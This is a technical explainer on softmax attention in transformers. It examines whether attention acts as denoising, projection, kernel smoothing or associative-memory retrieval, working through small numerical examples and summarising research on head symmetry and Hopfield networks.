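# Softmax attention as denoising or projection

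## Softmax attention, and what it would mean for it to remove something

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models and many vision models, use softmax attention to move information between parts of their input. A transformer splits the input into tokens (word fragments in text, small patches in an image) and represents each token by a list of numbers, its token vector. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and those around it, then uses the result to update the token's vector. Averaging tends to keep what the vectors have in common and blur the rest. Several research groups have concluded from this that attention cleans token vectors, and have formalized this as denoising or as projection onto a structure that the tokens share. How far that is true depends on what "cleaning" means and on the model's other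 computations around the average.

### One attention head

An attention layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Write xⱼ for the vector of token j. The head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query qⱼ = Qxⱼ, a key kⱼ = Kxⱼ and a value vⱼ = Vxⱼ. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key scores how well the two match. In the standard form, which Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, writes out for a language model, token i then places on token j the weight

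aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and m runs over all the tokens that token i may read, which in most language models means itself and the tokens before it. Exponentiating a list of scores and dividing by the total is the softmax. The weights are positive and sum to one. (If all keys have the same length, they are also the weights of a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of the distance between query and key.) The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix O maps the average back to the size of a token vector:

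hᵢ = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provides the second way of writing attention. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads, and the combined value-output matrix, OV, determines what the head takes from each token and the form in which it passes that on. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output is linear in the token vectors.

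The head's output does not replace the old vector. A skip connection adds it to what was there. In the arrangement that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe for the models they study, each layer performs two such additions:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x)), then x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The running sum x is the residual stream. Norm is a normalisation step, usually RMSNorm in recent models. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The division gives every vector entering an attention layer the same length, though the learned factors can then change it. Norm acts only on the copy passed to the layer, so the stream itself keeps its size.

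### Noise, projection and the posterior mean

Calling part of a vector noise requires a clean vector to compare it with, and toy problems provide one. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) draw a clean vector from a known distribution, add independent Gaussian noise to each entry, and have a network estimate the original. This task is called denoising, and the estimate is usually scored by its mean squared error. The estimate that minimizes this error is the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible clean vectors, weighted by their probability given the noisy one. This is because the expected squared error of any estimate equals the spread of the possible clean vectors around the posterior mean, which no estimate can change, plus the squared distance between the estimate and the posterior mean.

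A projection is a linear map P that keeps the part of a vector inside some subspace and sets the rest to zero, so that applying it twice changes nothing more (PP = P). Projecting and denoising are close relatives, but they are different operations. Suppose the clean vectors lie in a subspace, with variance s² in each direction of it, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Then, as Smart and colleagues show, the posterior mean of a noisy vector x is

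s² / (s² + σ²) · Px

The posterior mean projects the noisy vector onto the subspace and then shrinks it. With 16 dimensions, an 8-dimensional subspace, signal variance s² = 2 and noise variance σ² = 1 per dimension, leaving the noisy vector alone gives an expected squared error of 16. Projection reduces this to 8, and the posterior mean reduces it to about 5.3. The remaining error comes from noise inside the subspace, which can't be distinguished from signal.

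A trained language model has no clean copies of its token vectors. We can only identify a shared structure, meaning a subspace, curved surface or set of clusters that a group of the vectors lies near, and call whatever doesn't fit it the deviation. Deviation is a weaker notion than noise because it can include useful information. If the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" share a direction that marks them as cities, the deviation includes whatever distinguishes the two cities, and a model that removed it would do worse.

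*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a group of tokens as the size of the part inside the group's subspace divided by the size of the part outside it. This is a ratio of lengths, whereas engineers often use squared lengths, and it always depends on a subspace chosen beforehand.

### Three versions of the claim

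The simplest version of the claim is that averaging cancels deviations. If the tokens' deviations are independent with variance σ², and the weights do not depend on them, the average's deviation has variance σ² Σⱼ aᵢⱼ². With equal weights on N tokens this is σ²/N, so the typical deviation falls by a factor of √N while the shared part is unchanged. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (2026) tests a setting of this kind, in which many informative tokens carry a weak common signal among irrelevant ones. Over 30 runs, the direction that the attention dynamics settled on had a mean alignment of 0.9965 with the true one, where 1 is perfect, which the paper attributes to the aggregation of many informative tokens. This version relies entirely on cancellation between tokens, since the average cannot scale down a value based on its content. As Wang points out, the output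 is linear in the values, so the average preserves interference as well as it preserves signal.

In a second version, attention projects token vectors onto a shared subspace. One source for it is *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), which starts from a single noisy token near one of several subspaces and derives a denoising step that resembles an attention layer with one head per subspace. The token has no neighbours to average with, so the denoising comes from the matrices, which already contain the subspaces, and the softmax only selects which subspace applies.

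In the third version, attention pulls a vector towards a stored pattern. If the clean vectors are a handful of fixed points μₐ, all of the same length and equally likely, the posterior mean is an average of those points with weights proportional to exp(μₐ·x/σ²). This is attention with the stored points as both keys and values. If the points differ in length, the correct weights contain an extra offset for each point, and *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) notes that standard dot-product attention cannot encode it. Smart and colleagues argue that the equal-length condition is less artificial than it looks, since RMSNorm puts the inputs of many practical transformers on a sphere.

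Cancellation needs many tokens, deviations that differ from token to token, and fairly even weights. Projection needs matrices that fit the subspace. Retrieval needs patterns that are already clean, and it usually needs uneven weights so that one pattern gets most of the weight.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0.4), (1, −0.4) and (1, 0). They share the first entry, and the second is each token's deviation from the mean. Q, K, V and O are all the identity matrix, the division by √d and the normalisation are left out, and every token can attend to every other.

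For the first token, the scores are 1.16 with itself, 0.84 with the second token and 1 with the third. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.39, 0.28 and 0.33. The weighted average is about (1, 0.04), so about 11% of the deviation remains. This example is favorable because the three deviations add up to exactly zero. For independent random deviations and the same weights, the variance formula gives a typical remainder of 58%.

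The skip connection changes the result more than the choice of numbers does. Adding the average to the old vector gives about (2, 0.44), so the deviation is slightly larger than it was at the start. But its ratio to the shared part has fallen from 0.40 to 0.22, which means the signal-to-noise ratio has risen from 2.5 to about 4.5.

Sharper attention would not help here. Multiplying all scores by 20 gives the first token a weight of about 96% on itself. Its output is then (1, 0.38), which is still noisy because a head that retrieves from noisy tokens also retrieves their noise.

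No choice of weights can remove a deviation that all the tokens share. If we add 0.3 to the second entry of each token, the tokens become (1, 0.7), (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.3), and the head's output for the first token is now about (1, 0.37). Because the weights sum to one, the output keeps the full 0.3, plus about 0.07 left over from the token's own 0.4. The three vectors alone also don't show that the 0.3 is an error, since they look just like clean data scattered around (1, 0.3). A head could treat the offset as an error only if its matrices already singled out the second entry.

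### Three routes to removal

With a skip connection in place, a deviation can shrink in three ways, and they leave different traces.

The example shows *dilution followed by normalisation*. The head adds more of the shared part while the deviation stays roughly the same, and the next layer's normalisation divides both by the new, larger length. Scaled to length 1, the first token goes from (0.93, 0.37) to (0.98, 0.22). The denoising theorem of Wang and colleagues relies entirely on this mechanism. In their proof, the part of each token inside its own subspace grows by a fixed factor with every layer while the noise term stays the same, so the ratio of signal to noise increases. A threshold on the softmax also makes each token attend only to itself, so the proof doesn't use averaging over neighbours.

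Real transformers meet the basic conditions for dilution. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the length of the residual stream vector tends to grow with depth whenever the updates have a component along the vector already there. Normalisation then discards the length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how any one layer's share of the stream shrinks as more is added. The developers of the Kimi models also call this effect dilution, and they treat it as a defect to repair. Useful content fades in the same way unless later layers keep adding to it, so dilution denoises only if the additions favour the shared part. Even then, the deviation is still in the stream, and a later layer with large enough weights in that direction can read it.

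*A skip connection that shrinks the old vector* gets rid of some of it in absolute terms. Smart and colleagues derive an update of this form by treating attention as a step downhill on an energy, a number assigned to each state of the vector:

new x = (1 − γ/α) · old x + γ · (weighted average of the context tokens)

Here γ is the step size and α is a constant that sets the scale of the output. With γ = α, the old vector disappears and only attention's output remains. With α = 1 and γ = ½, the example gives (1, 0.22). Keeping part of the old vector makes sense when the clean vectors form clusters with some width instead of single points. The posterior mean then keeps a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the noisy vector, where s² is now the variance within a cluster, and takes the rest from the weighted average of the cluster centres.

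The standard skip connection has no such factor, and adding one need not change much. The result (1, 0.22) is half the earlier (2, 0.44), so the two are identical after normalisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that keeps the numbers in its stream from growing by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of sublayers accumulated so far. The report presents this change as a drop-in replacement because RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on overall scale. The division shrinks old and new contributions together, so it doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio, which requires a factor that lowers the old vector relative to the new one.

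With a plain skip connection, attention can remove something from the stream only by *subtracting it through the value-output (OV) matrix*. Elhage and colleagues observe that what a layer has written stays in its subspace unless another layer deletes it. They saw hints of heads that do this, whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues and which attend mostly to the current token. In the example, suppose OV sets the first entry to zero and flips the sign of the second. If the head attends only to the token itself, it adds (0, −0.4) and leaves (1, 0). If it keeps the weights 0.39, 0.28 and 0.33, it adds only (0, −0.04) and leaves (1, 0.36).

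So averaging works against subtracting a token's own deviation, because the head needs that deviation as input and averaging removes it. A deviation common to all tokens survives averaging, and a sign-flipping matrix can then subtract it.

### What would count as evidence

Results about this support claims of different strength. A construction with chosen weights proves that attention can perform an operation. The theorem of Wang and colleagues is of this kind, since it assumes that the subspaces are known and builds them into the matrices. Weights found by training on a toy task also show that gradient descent finds such a solution from a random start. In the experiments of Smart and colleagues, however, the training loss was the squared distance to the clean vector, so the network was trained directly to denoise. A language model is instead trained to predict the next token, an objective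 that doesn't involve clean vectors.

Measurements in full models are hard to interpret. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between what a sublayer adds and the residual stream it adds to. They interpreted negative values as erasing features, positive values as strengthening them, and values near zero as writing something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school maths problems, the values were mostly positive near the start. The layers then tended to erase features for the rest of the first half, and switched sharply to strengthening them around the middle. The three-token example shows the limits of this measure. The averaging head's output has a cosine of about 0.94 with the old vector, which counts as strengthening, even though the signal-to-noise ratio nearly doubles. The subtracting head that attends to itself has a cosine of about −0.37. The cosine therefore detects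 subtraction but misses dilution, and we can't tell from a negative value whether the erased part was noise. Csordás and colleagues note two further limits. Models probably pack many features into overlapping directions, and the measure doesn't detect new features written in the same step as an erasure.

Some form of subtraction is common in full models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in five of the seven model families they examined. The pattern is absent at the start of training and builds up during pretraining. This is good evidence that trained transformers remove things from the stream, but weak evidence that attention acts as a denoiser, because the MLPs also take part. In addition, a layer partly reverses the contribution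 of the layer just before it, which need not be a deviation from anything the tokens share.

One measurement is evidence against the projection version. Projecting a set of vectors onto a small subspace should lower their effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracked effective rank through the models Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets. At the bottleneck layer, attention raised it by about 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The two changes had opposite signs in all six combinations of model and dataset. These are small effects at a single layer, and a head could still project within its own subspace while the attention sublayer as a whole spreads the vectors out.

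## Attention as a kernel-weighted average

Softmax attention has the same form as an estimator that Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed in 1964, which uses weighted averages to recover a curve from noisy measurements. The match holds for every attention head, including one with random weights, so it does not by itself show that a trained head removes noise. Whether it does depends on which tokens the head treats as close, how widely it averages, and what it averages.

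### The Nadaraya–Watson estimator

Suppose someone has measured a function f at the points x₁, …, xₙ, and each measurement yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus random noise. To estimate f at a new point x, the estimator averages all the measurements and gives the most weight to those taken near x. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, write it with a Gaussian kernel:

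f̂(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets how quickly a measurement's weight falls with its distance from x. A measurement at distance h gets 61% of the weight of one at x, and one at distance 3h gets about 1%.

In attention, the query takes the place of x, the keys take the place of the measured points, and the values take the place of the measurements. The kernel is exp(q·k/√d), and the softmax divides each kernel value by their sum. In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) wrote attention this way for any non-negative kernel. In their version, the mask that stops a token from attending to later ones determines which terms enter the sum.

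### The key factor

The attention kernel contains a dot product where the Gaussian contains a distance. Expanding the squared distance connects the two:

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q·k + ‖k‖²

Solving for q·k and exponentiating gives

exp(q·k) = exp(−‖q − k‖²/2) · exp(‖q‖²/2) · exp(‖k‖²/2)

For a given query, the factor exp(‖q‖²/2) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels, but the key factor exp(‖k‖²/2) varies between tokens and remains. *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2026) proves that attention is therefore Gaussian smoothing with an extra weight on each key, and that these weights cancel if all keys have the same norm. With the usual division by √d, the bandwidth is the fourth root of d (about 2.8 for d = 64) and the key factor becomes exp(‖k‖²/(2√d)).

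If two keys are equally far from a query, the longer one gets more weight. For d = 64, a key of length 10 gets about 9.5 times the weight of a key of length 8. In the earlier example with tokens (1, 0.4), (1, −0.4) and (1, 0), a pure Gaussian kernel would give the first token weights of 0.38, 0.27 and 0.35. Attention gave 0.39, 0.28 and 0.33, because the two tokens with a deviation are slightly longer than the one without. This works against denoising because independent noise makes a vector longer on average, so when some tokens are noisier than others, the plain dot product gives the noisier ones more weight.

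When stored patterns μₐ differ in length, dot-product attention lacks the factor exp(−‖μₐ‖²/2σ²), which would exactly cancel the key factor. Ilin and colleagues show that a head can make this correction if each token carries its squared length as an extra input.

RMSNorm brings models closer to the condition by equalising the lengths of token vectors, but its learned scaling factors can partly undo this. The key matrix also typically reduces each vector from hundreds or thousands of numbers to 64 or 128, and the vectors differ in how much of their length lies in the directions it keeps.

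There is, however, a way to rewrite the scores so that the condition holds exactly. Absorb the learned factors into Q and K, and let x stand for a token vector after the division. Then

q·k = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) = (KᵀQxᵢ)·xⱼ

We can now treat xⱼ itself as the key and cᵢ = KᵀQxᵢ as the query. All these keys have the same length, so the weights are exactly Gaussian in the distance between cᵢ and xⱼ. (With rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, cᵢ changes with how far apart the tokens are in the text, and the query factor no longer cancels exactly.) The weights have this form for any Q and K, so a Gaussian shape is not evidence of smoothing. A head smooths only if cᵢ lies closest to tokens that resemble xᵢ, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that.

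### What the average removes and what it blurs

A wide kernel reduces noise by averaging many measurements, so the estimate has low variance. But it also includes measurements from places where f has a different value, and the resulting shift in the estimate is called bias. For a sine wave with 100 evenly spaced measurements per wavelength, a bandwidth of a tenth of a wavelength cuts the typical noise to 17% and keeps 82% of the wave's height. A bandwidth of a quarter of a wavelength cuts the noise to 11% but keeps only 29% of the height. The averaging removes both noise and real detail that vary over distances much shorter than the bandwidth.

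The best compromise depends on the dimension of the data. If f has a bounded slope, the squared bias grows like h². In D dimensions, about nhᴰ measurements fall within the bandwidth, so the variance shrinks like 1/(nhᴰ). Choosing h to balance the two gives a mean squared error that falls like n^(−2/(2+D)). Hsu and Lai obtain this rate, up to logarithmic factors, as a special case of their result. Halving the error then takes 2.8 times as many measurements in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten. D is the dimension of the surface on which the points lie, which can be much lower than the number of entries in each vector. Averaging over neighbouring token vectors therefore works well only if the vectors lie near a low-dimensional structure.

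Training can adjust the bandwidth h even though √d is constant. Doubling both Q and K doubles all distances between queries and keys, which has the same effect as halving h.

In Nadaraya-Watson regression, the input points are exact and only the measurements are noisy. In self-attention, one noisy vector supplies the query, the key and the value, so the noise affects the weights too. Under a true smoothing kernel, a token's own noise also gets the largest weight, because the token is at distance zero from itself. Hsu and Lai encounter the same problem when they make attention imitate the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, and they reduce the weight a token gives itself by raising the scores of all the other tokens.

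### From image patches to transformers

Antoni Buades, Bartomeu Coll and Jean-Michel Morel applied this kind of averaging to images in their 2005 paper *A Non-Local Algorithm for Image Denoising*. Their method, non-local means, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of other pixels. Each weight is a Gaussian function of the difference between the small patches around the two pixels, so pixels with similar surroundings count most. A pixel on one brick in a wall can therefore be averaged with pixels on a similar brick at the other end, whereas ordinary blurring uses only adjacent pixels. In attention terms, the patches are the queries and keys, and the pixels at their centres are the values.

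Comparing whole patches makes the weights more robust to noise. Independent noise adds the same expected amount to the squared difference between any two separate patches, and normalising the weights cancels any constant added to all the differences. The exception is a patch compared with itself, where the noise is identical and the difference is zero.

Tsai and colleagues credit the 2018 paper *Non-Local Neural Networks* with connecting this method to attention. Their contribution was to treat the kernel as a replaceable part. They trained small transformers with different kernels on German–English translation and on predicting Wikipedia text, with five random starts for each.

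One of these comparisons tests the key factor directly, because a Gaussian kernel of the distance between query and key lacks it. In translation, the Gaussian kernel had a BLEU score of 34.26 and the usual exponential kernel 33.98 (higher is better). In text prediction, perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, was 24.13 with the Gaussian kernel and 24.10 with the exponential (lower is better). The key factor evidently made little difference in these models. Using the same matrix for queries and keys, which makes the kernel symmetric, also changed little. BLEU went from 33.98 to 33.78, and perplexity from 24.10 to 24.01.

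These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models were small, and in the prediction task the part of the kernel that handles position stayed asymmetric throughout. The kernel view had a more lasting influence on efforts to make attention more efficient. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) used it to replace the softmax with a kernel that takes less compute.

### How symmetric trained heads are

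A similarity kernel gives a pair of tokens the same score in either order, but with separate query and key matrices, the attention score can change when the tokens are swapped. Token i's score for token j is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M = QᵀK. M splits uniquely into a symmetric part S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part T = (M − Mᵀ)/2. Swapping the tokens leaves S's contribution to the score unchanged and flips the sign of T's.

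For the scores to define a distance, the skew part must vanish and S must also have no negative eigenvalues, since those would give some vectors a negative squared length. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, examined all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of S are negative in every one. O'Desky proves that this follows from the architecture: almost any pair of query and key matrices has the property if the head dimension is at most half the size of a token vector. The reason is visible in a token's score with itself:

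Qx·Kx = ¼‖(Q + K)x‖² − ¼‖(Q − K)x‖²

The first term is a squared length. The second is subtracted, and it is zero for all x only if Q and K are equal. Two very different tokens can therefore count as close, or even as closer than two identical tokens.

Positive and negative eigenvalues can be equal in number but differ in size. In O'Desky's classification, the positive ones dominate in 57.4% of heads and the negative ones in 14.1%, while the remaining 28.5% are close to balanced. For vectors in random directions, a head in the negative group gives a token a lower score with itself than with an unrelated token, on average, which is the opposite of smoothing.

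Training seems to push heads towards symmetry. O'Desky measured the share of M's squared size that lies in S. For random matrices, this share is just over one half. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of heads exceed that baseline, though this count includes heads that exceed it only slightly.

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) argue that the symmetry of M depends on the training objective. When token j helps to predict token i, the training step adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to M. Encoder models such as BERT fill in missing words from both sides, so each pair contributes in both orders and the additions are roughly symmetric. Decoder models such as GPT predict each token only from earlier ones, so each pair contributes in one order. In pretrained models for text, images and audio, encoders were consistently more symmetric than decoders. When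 Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models from scratch, the decoders ended up with almost no symmetry, and their middle layers became strongly skew-symmetric.

Symmetry also appears to help encoders. A 4-layer encoder that started with symmetric matrices needed 73% fewer passes over Wikipedia text to reach the final loss of an ordinary encoder. The advantage shrank to 20% with 12 layers, and on one of the other two datasets the 12-layer model did not benefit.

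### What the skew part contributes

The sizes of the two parts depend on the text as well as the weights. In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) computed the full table of scores between tokens for 1,776 heads in five models, on six short texts, and split each table into its symmetric and skew parts. The skew part was larger in only 48 of the 720 heads of GPT-2 Large and 17 of the 384 heads of Pythia-410M. The median ratio of skew to symmetric size was below 0.7 in the GPT-2 models, 0.39 in Pythia and about 0.7 in BERT. At a ratio of 0.7, the skew part accounts for about a third of the total squared size.

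They then removed each part from GPT-2 Large without retraining it. Perplexity rose from 14.1 to 985 without the skew part and to 12,034 without the symmetric part. Removing the symmetric part does more damage, but removing either one makes the model useless.

Both results should be treated with caution. As *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) points out, Jamil and Kapadia did not use a random-matrix baseline. A constant shared by all of a head's scores also counts as symmetric, although the softmax cancels it. This may help explain why BERT looks no more symmetric than GPT-2 here, while Saponati and colleagues, who measured the weights, found encoders more symmetric.

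The removal test has another problem in GPT-2, where a token can attend only to earlier tokens. For any pair of different tokens, the model uses only one of the two scores. Removing the skew part replaces that score with the average of the two, which could do damage even if the heads did not need asymmetry.

Training models under a restriction avoids this problem. Candanedo (2026), in *Attention Geometry*, trained three language models of about 200 million parameters from scratch and compared their bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of unseen text:

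| Form of the score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.8471 |
| S without negative eigenvalues, skew part free | 0.8492 |
| Pure distance, no skew part | 0.8621 |

Removing the negative eigenvalues worsens performance by about 0.2%, and using the pure smoothing kernel worsens it by about 1.8%. With only one training run per variant, the 0.2% difference could be chance. The 1.8% difference can't be attributed to removing the skew part alone, because the kernel's distance form also lacks the key factor and has fewer weights.

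A model can lose much of one ability while its average performance barely changes. Candanedo switched a pretrained model of about 1.9 billion parameters between the unrestricted form and the form without negative eigenvalues, training it further after each switch. Accuracy on induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) was 57% with the restriction, rose to 83% without it, and fell to 47% when it was restored, while bits per byte stayed between 0.662 and 0.669. The sizes of these changes are only indicative, because the results come from successive stages of one model with unequal amounts of training.

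To continue a pattern, an attention head must find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. It does this by comparing the current token with the token before each candidate. A token's identity and the identity of its predecessor can occupy different directions in the token vectors. If a matrix M only links two separate sets of directions, its symmetric part always has negative eigenvalues, and removing them forces the head to also reward resemblance between the current token and the candidate.

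Image generators are a fairer test of the smoothing view, since they are trained to turn noise into images and their attention runs in both directions. Candanedo adapted a pretrained generator, SiT-XL/2, to the restricted forms and measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. It was 2.77 for the original, 2.93 without negative eigenvalues and 8.12 with the pure distance kernel, even after further training. *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition* (2026) likewise reports that the symmetric part preserves the overall structure of objects in such models, while the skew part carries fine, irregular detail. So attention layers do better with a kernel that is not a measure of similarity, even when the network as a whole removes noise.

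### Where the identity ends

The value map also lets attention depart from smoothing. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts y from x, and y can be a different kind of quantity from x. The estimator denoises only when each value is a noisy copy of the desired output. A head that finds similar tokens and passes on their grammatical role still computes a Nadaraya–Watson estimate, but it does not denoise the tokens.

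Hsu and Lai's main result is that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate the Nadaraya–Watson estimate of any sufficiently smooth function, given the right input vectors. For each function, they construct a list of vectors, each of which solves a set of linear equations that match the attention scores to the exponents of a Gaussian kernel. The layer smooths because of these inputs, without its weights being fitted to the task.

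Mathematically, every attention head therefore computes a kernel-weighted average, which can be written in Gaussian form once the key factor is included. The further claim that a trained head smooths is empirical. For it to hold, the head must give most weight to tokens that resemble the one it updates, its bandwidth must be wide enough to cancel noise but narrow enough to keep real differences, and its value map must pass on what those tokens share.

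Ilin and colleagues checked the first of these conditions in a case where it was likely to hold. They trained a small transformer to estimate a probability density from sample points, a task for which kernel smoothing is the classical method. The attention weights, averaged over the first layer's eight heads, closely matched a Gaussian kernel. The individual heads differed, with three attending to points at close and middle range, four to points in particular directions, and one to points far away.

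## Attention as retrieval from an associative memory

The formula for a kernel-weighted average also describes a memory that repairs damaged patterns. The keys are the stored patterns, the query is a damaged copy of one of them, and attention moves the query towards the patterns it most resembles. Unlike kernel smoothing, this view includes an energy that falls with every update, which we can use to work out where repeated updates would end. The match is exact only for heads whose values equal their keys, and ordinary training does not enforce that.

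### The Hopfield network

John Hopfield described the original model in 1982. It stores N patterns mᵢ, each a list of d entries that are either +1 or −1. The network's state s is a list of the same kind. Apart from a constant factor, its energy is

E(s) = −½ Σᵢ (mᵢ·s)²

The dot product mᵢ·s, or overlap, is the number of entries on which the pattern and the state agree minus the number on which they differ. The energy is therefore low when the state closely matches a stored pattern. (It is equally low for the exact opposite of a pattern, because of the square.)

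To repair a damaged pattern, the network starts from it and updates one entry at a time. Entry j takes the sign of

Σᵢ mᵢⱼ (mᵢ·s)

so each stored pattern pushes the entry towards its own value, with a strength equal to its overlap with the state. These updates lower the energy until no single change can lower it further. If all goes well, the state is then the undamaged pattern.

Recall fails when the combined push from the other stored patterns outweighs the push from the correct one. Suppose d = 100 and the state is a stored pattern with 10 entries flipped. The state's overlap with the correct pattern is 80, while its overlap with an unrelated random pattern is typically about ±10. The pushes from N unrelated patterns partly cancel, leaving a total of about 10√N. In general, the correct push grows like d and the interference like √(Nd), so N can grow only in proportion to d. *Hopfield Networks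 is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) gives the capacity as about 0.138d if small errors are acceptable, or 14 patterns for d = 100.

### Why sharper energies store more

In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square in the energy with a higher power n. Each pattern then pushes with a strength of roughly its overlap to the power n − 1. With n = 4, the correct pattern in the example pushes with 80³ = 512,000 and a typical unrelated one with 10³ = 1,000. The ratio between them rises from 8 to 512, so it takes far more unrelated patterns to outweigh the correct one. The correct push grows like dⁿ⁻¹ and the interference like √(N dⁿ⁻¹), so the capacity is proportional to dⁿ⁻¹.

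Mete Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential in 2017, which raised the capacity to 2^(d/2), about 10¹⁵ patterns for d = 100. At that limit, however, the network can only recognise intact patterns, because the region around each pattern from which it can recover has shrunk to nothing. Their theorem, which Ramsauer and colleagues restate, also covers damaged inputs, and the capacity falls as the network has to repair more damage. If it has to repair 10% of the entries, the formula gives about 10⁸ patterns for d = 100, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem concerns the limit of large d.

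### The log-sum-exp energy and its update

Token vectors have real-valued entries, so the comparison with attention needs a continuous version of this memory. For stored patterns xᵢ and a state ξ, Ramsauer and colleagues use the energy

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖² + constant

The first term is low when ξ has a large dot product with at least one pattern, and the second prevents ξ from growing without limit. A high inverse temperature β makes the energy depend almost entirely on the best-matching pattern.

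Differentiating gives

∇E(ξ) = ξ − Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

The pᵢ are the softmax weights for the scores β xᵢ·ξ. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts ∇E from ξ, so the old state cancels and only the weighted average remains:

new ξ = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

The update never raises the energy, although a fixed step size can usually overshoot a minimum and do so. The first term of the energy is concave, so its tangent at the current state never lies below it. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a bowl-shaped function that touches the energy at the current state and is at least as high everywhere else. The update moves to the bottom of this bowl, Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, so the energy there is no higher than at the current state. Ramsauer and colleagues use this argument to prove that the energy converges to a stationary value under repeated updates.

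This update is softmax attention when the patterns are the keys, the state is the query, β = 1/√d, and the values are the same vectors as the keys. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) describes the match more narrowly, as single-head attention whose projection matrices are all the identity.

The energy is also closely related to denoising. If all the patterns have the same length, completing the square turns it into

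E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(−β‖ξ − xᵢ‖²/2) + constant

Up to scale, the sum is the probability density of a randomly chosen pattern plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/β. Lowering the energy therefore means moving to where noisy copies of the patterns are more common. If the actual noise variance is σ² and β = 1/σ², the first update from a noisy vector gives the posterior mean. Further updates generally move away from it, which is why a single step can denoise better than full retrieval.

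### How much the memory guarantees

The continuous memory still has exponential capacity. For random patterns of equal length, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − p it can store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) patterns, where c depends on β, d, p and the patterns' length. This lower bound is modest at realistic sizes, about 7 patterns for d = 20 and 11 for d = 75 with their example settings and p = 0.001. The true capacity may be much higher, but the theorem does not show that an attention head of ordinary size can store a vast number of patterns.

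They also prove that one update is often enough. Define the separation Δᵢ of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. After one update, the distance to the correct pattern is at most

2(N − 1) M exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2Mr))

where M is the length of the longest pattern and r is the larger of two distances from the pattern, that of the query and that of the nearby fixed point. For patterns at right angles to each other with equal length M, Δᵢ is M², so the exponent helps only if the query starts within half a pattern's length of the right answer. One-step retrieval thus needs patterns that are far apart and a query that is already fairly clean.

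### Three kinds of fixed point

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Repeated updates can settle at a fixed point near a single pattern, near the average of a group of similar patterns, or near the average of all patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call the second kind a metastable state.

Take three patterns of length 1 in the plane: A = (0.94, 0.34), B = (0.94, −0.34) and C = (−1, 0). A and B are 40 degrees apart, and C points away from both. Starting from A, repeated updates lead to different places depending on β:

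| β | End point | Nearest description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.32, 0) | average of all three, which is (0.29, 0) |
| 5 | (0.94, 0) | average of A and B |
| 20 | (0.94, 0.335) | A itself, whose second entry is 0.342 |

At β = 5, the memory separates C from the other two patterns but not A from B. A and B separate at about β = 8.5. Even at β = 20, the end point isn't exactly A, because B keeps a small weight. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) points out that softmax never gives any pattern a weight of zero, and replaces it with functions that can, which makes exact retrieval possible.

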